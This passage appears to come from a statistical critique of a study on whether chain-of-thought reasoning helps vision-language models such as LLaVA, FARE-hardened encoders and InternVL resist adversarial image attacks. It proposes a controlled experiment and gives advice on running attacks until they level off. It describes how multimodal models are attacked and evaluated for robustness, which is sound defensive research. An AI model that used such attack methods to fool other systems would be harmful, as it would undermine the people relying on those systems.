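McDonald and colleagues conclude that only the adversarially trained models, FARE and Delta2, showed a significant benefit from reasoning on attacked images. They used McNemar's test, which compares the number of wrong answers that reasoning corrected with the number of right answers it made wrong. If reasoning made no difference on average, the two numbers should be about equal, and the p-value is the probability of an imbalance at least as large as the one observed. It was 0.042 for LLaVA, 0.0046 for FARE and 0.0045 for Delta2. Their threshold for significance was 0.01, but all three results would have been significant at the more common threshold of 0.05.

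Working backwards from the p-values gives the approximate numbers of changed answers on attacked images.

| | Corrected by reasoning | Spoiled by reasoning | Net gain | Corrections as a share of changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 27 | 14 | 13 images | 66% |
| FARE | 32 | 13 | 19 images | 71% |
| Delta2 | 41 | 19 | 22 images | 68% |

FARE's gain is 9.5 points, with a standard error of about 3.3, and LLaVA's is 6.5 points, with a standard error of about 3.2. Only FARE's gain is far enough from zero to pass the threshold, but the difference between the two gains is 3.0 points (six images out of 200), with a standard error of about 4.6. The data are therefore compatible with equal benefits, and also with a considerably larger benefit for FARE.

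A direct test of the hypothesis would check whether the attack reduces the benefit of reasoning more in LLaVA than in FARE. Reasoning improved LLaVA's score by 12.5 points on clean images and 6.5 on attacked ones, a reduction of 6 points, while FARE's gain showed no reduction. If the four gains are treated as independent, the difference between the two models' reductions has a standard error of roughly 6 points. The difference is in the predicted direction, but 200 images are too few to establish it.

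### The check with larger models

LLaVA is small by current standards, so its weak result might come from its size rather than its lack of adversarial training. McDonald and colleagues repeated the test on two much larger models, also without adversarial training. This time they offered all 1,000 ImageNet labels as possible answers, which lowered the larger models' clean accuracy to about that of the small ones.

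| | Clean, at once | Clean, with reasoning | Attacked, at once | Attacked, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 63.5 | 68.5 | 27.0 | 27.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-72B | 57.0 | 67.5 | 13.0 | 18.0 |

Size clearly did not protect these models. Qwen classified fewer than a quarter as many images correctly under attack as without it. The effect of reasoning is less clear. Llama gained almost nothing on attacked images, but its gain on clean images also missed the 0.01 threshold (p = 0.019), so reasoning may not have helped it much on this task. Qwen gained 5 points on attacked images, which narrowly missed the threshold (p = 0.013). This is half its gain on clean images in points, but a larger relative increase in correct answers (38%, compared with 18% on clean images), so whether the attack reduced the benefit of reasoning for Qwen depends on which measure is used.

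The simple model of ruined images does slightly worse here. It predicts 29.1% for Llama, which is off by about three images, and 15.4% for Qwen, which is off by about five.

Neither large model had a robust counterpart, so this check cannot show that adversarial training would make reasoning more useful at that size. It does rule out scale alone as the cause of the benefit seen in FARE and Delta2. Any closer comparison between large and small models is unreliable because the number of labels also changed.

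### One reasoning model with two encoders

The cleanest contrast in the paper uses InternVL 3.5 gpt-oss-20B, an open reasoning model that accepts images. McDonald and colleagues hardened its vision encoder with the FARE procedure, then compared the model's results with the original and hardened encoders, keeping the language model, attacked images and questions the same. They also fixed the number of reasoning tokens, up to 2,048, and then started the final answer for the model so that it could not reason further.

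Longer reasoning raised accuracy on the attacked images only a little with the original encoder, but much more with the hardened one. On a picture of a weevil, the hardened model's reasoning mentioned the insect's characteristic snout 28 times. The original model mentioned it four times, concluded that it was absent and answered wrongly.

This removes many of the differences between LLaVA, FARE and Delta2 and extends the result to a model trained to reason. It is good evidence that a better encoder can make reasoning more useful on attacked images. It does not show why, because the FARE procedure makes the encoder both less vulnerable and more familiar in its output. The hardened model may also just have more images to reason about, because more of them survive the attack.

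Results at other training settings complicate the hypothesis. McDonald and colleagues hardened the encoder at several training budgets. Models trained at 4/255 were more accurate on attacked images after one token of reasoning than models trained at larger budgets, but they barely improved with longer reasoning. In this comparison, the initially more robust models gained less, which is the opposite of the rich-get-richer pattern. Models trained at budgets above 6/255 kept their clean accuracy and improved with longer reasoning. The model in the paper's main figure is an early checkpoint from the 12/255 run.

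McDonald and colleagues suggest that training at the smaller budget had already used up most of the possible gains from reasoning. That is possible, but it makes the hypothesis difficult to refute. A large gain from reasoning would confirm it, and a small gain in a robust model could be explained by training having already supplied the benefit. To make the hypothesis testable, its supporters would have to say in advance which robust models should gain and which should not.

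The lower clean accuracy of the models trained at 4/255 points to another explanation. Training at this small budget reduced the attack's effect more easily but did worse on the part of the objective that preserves the encoder's output on clean images. If this made the encoder's output less useful to the language model, reasoning might add little on any image, attacked or not. The paper's curves for this experiment show longer reasoning only on attacked images, and its clean accuracies come from one token of reasoning. Curves for clean images at every length would show whether the flat lines depend on the attacks.

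Averaging over 30 runs reduces the effect of random variation in the model's answers, but all 30 runs used the same 200 pictures. If a model's accuracy is near 50%, the choice of pictures alone gives a standard error of about 3.5 points, and more runs on the same pictures will not reduce it. Comparing two models on the same pictures cancels some, but not all, of this error.

### An experiment that could separate the causes

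A better experiment would independently vary the training data, the kind of change to the image and the amount of reasoning. It could use a single reasoning model, such as InternVL, with three versions of its encoder. The first is the original, the second has FARE training on attacked photographs, and the third has the same training on the same photographs, but with random noise of equal size in place of each attack. The third encoder is a placebo control for adversarial training, because its training photographs are altered but not optimised to fool it.

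The experimenter would also leave some subjects out of the extra training. For example, the photographs might show vehicles but no animals. The model would then have seen clean animals in its original training and attacked vehicles in the extra training, but never an attacked animal. Attacked vehicles would therefore be nearer to the training data than attacked animals, even with the same attack and budget. This varies nearness without changing the attacker's options, which shrinking the budget cannot do. It also tests compositional generalisation directly, because an attacked animal combines two things that the model learned separately. To check that animals are not simply harder to classify, the experimenter would give a second set of encoders the extra training on animals instead of vehicles.

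Every model would then answer questions about the same images in four forms, both at once and after reasoning.

- **Clean images** show how much reasoning improves ordinary accuracy.
- **Images with random noise** move every colour value up or down by the full budget, so they lie as far from the originals as an attack could put them. They show the effect of distance when nobody has chosen the direction.
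- **Fixed attacked images**, computed on encoders unrelated to any in the experiment, show the effect of reasoning when it cannot interfere with the search.
- **Newly attacked images** come from a separate attack on each model in each condition, which runs until its success rate stops rising.

Random noise of the same size as the attack will probably be a mild test. *Beyond False Stability* (2026) reports that CLIP models' accuracy on clean images falls only gradually as random noise gets stronger. If noise at 16/255 does little harm and an attack at 16/255 does a lot, pixel distance explains little of the attack's effect. But an attack also moves the embedding much farther than noise of the same size, so the experimenter should add a condition with enough noise to move the embedding equally far. Testing several strengths is practical. *Visual CoT Makes VLMs Smarter but More Fragile* (2025)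 used eight kinds of image corruption, including noise and blur, at five strengths each, as well as attacks at five strengths, which differed in settings such as the number and size of the steps.

The test needs both fixed and newly attacked images because a fixed attack is easy to disrupt. Malik and colleagues applied strong random transformations to attacked images before passing them to an undefended model. The attacker had the model's weights but did not know about the transformations, and accuracy rose from near zero to about the level of robust models. A model that resizes or crops images differently from the attacker's models could accidentally gain a similar advantage, which an attack on the complete system would remove.

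The results would favour different explanations depending on their pattern.

| Result | Explanation it supports |
|---|---|
| Reasoning helps as much on clean images as on attacked ones | Reasoning improves general accuracy |
| Reasoning helps on fixed attacked images, but the benefit disappears under a long new attack | The fixed attack was too weak |
| Reasoning lowers the success of short attacks but not of long ones | Reasoning makes the search harder |
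| The benefit survives long attacks and is larger for subjects with attacked versions in training | Nearness to the training data matters |
| The benefit survives long attacks and is equal for both groups of subjects | Adversarial training removed weaknesses more generally |
| The noise-trained encoder gives as much benefit as the FARE encoder | Familiarity with altered images is enough |

More than one of these results could occur together, so the experimenter should estimate how large each effect is instead of looking for a single winner. For the comparison between subjects, the quantity of interest is

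(G_attacked − G_clean) for vehicles − (G_attacked − G_clean) for animals,

where G is the number of points that reasoning adds. Subtracting the gain on clean images removes any general improvement in accuracy. Averaging this quantity over the two sets of encoders, with the roles of vehicles and animals exchanged in the second set, removes fixed differences between the subjects. If reasoning adds 10 points on attacked vehicles, 9 on clean vehicles, 4 on attacked animals and 8 on clean animals, the result is 1 − (−4) = 5 points in favour of nearness.

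The experiment would need many more than 200 images. If answers vary as much as they did for LLaVA and FARE, an evaluator would need about 3,700 images to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference between just two gains at the 0.05 significance level. The quantity above combines four gains, so testing it would take roughly twice as many.

Training the encoders should take little computation, since FARE training is brief. Attacking a reasoning model is harder because each change to the image can change the reasoning, so an attack computed for one chain of reasoning may fail on the next. The attacker has to generate new reasoning repeatedly and average over it, which takes more computation as the reasoning gets longer. If every condition gets the same amount of computation, the attack will be weakest where the reasoning is longest, and the experiment will reintroduce the difference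 in attack strength that it was meant to remove. The experimenter therefore has to run each attack until it levels off, then use a planted weakness, as in the binarization test, to check that the attack isn't just stuck.
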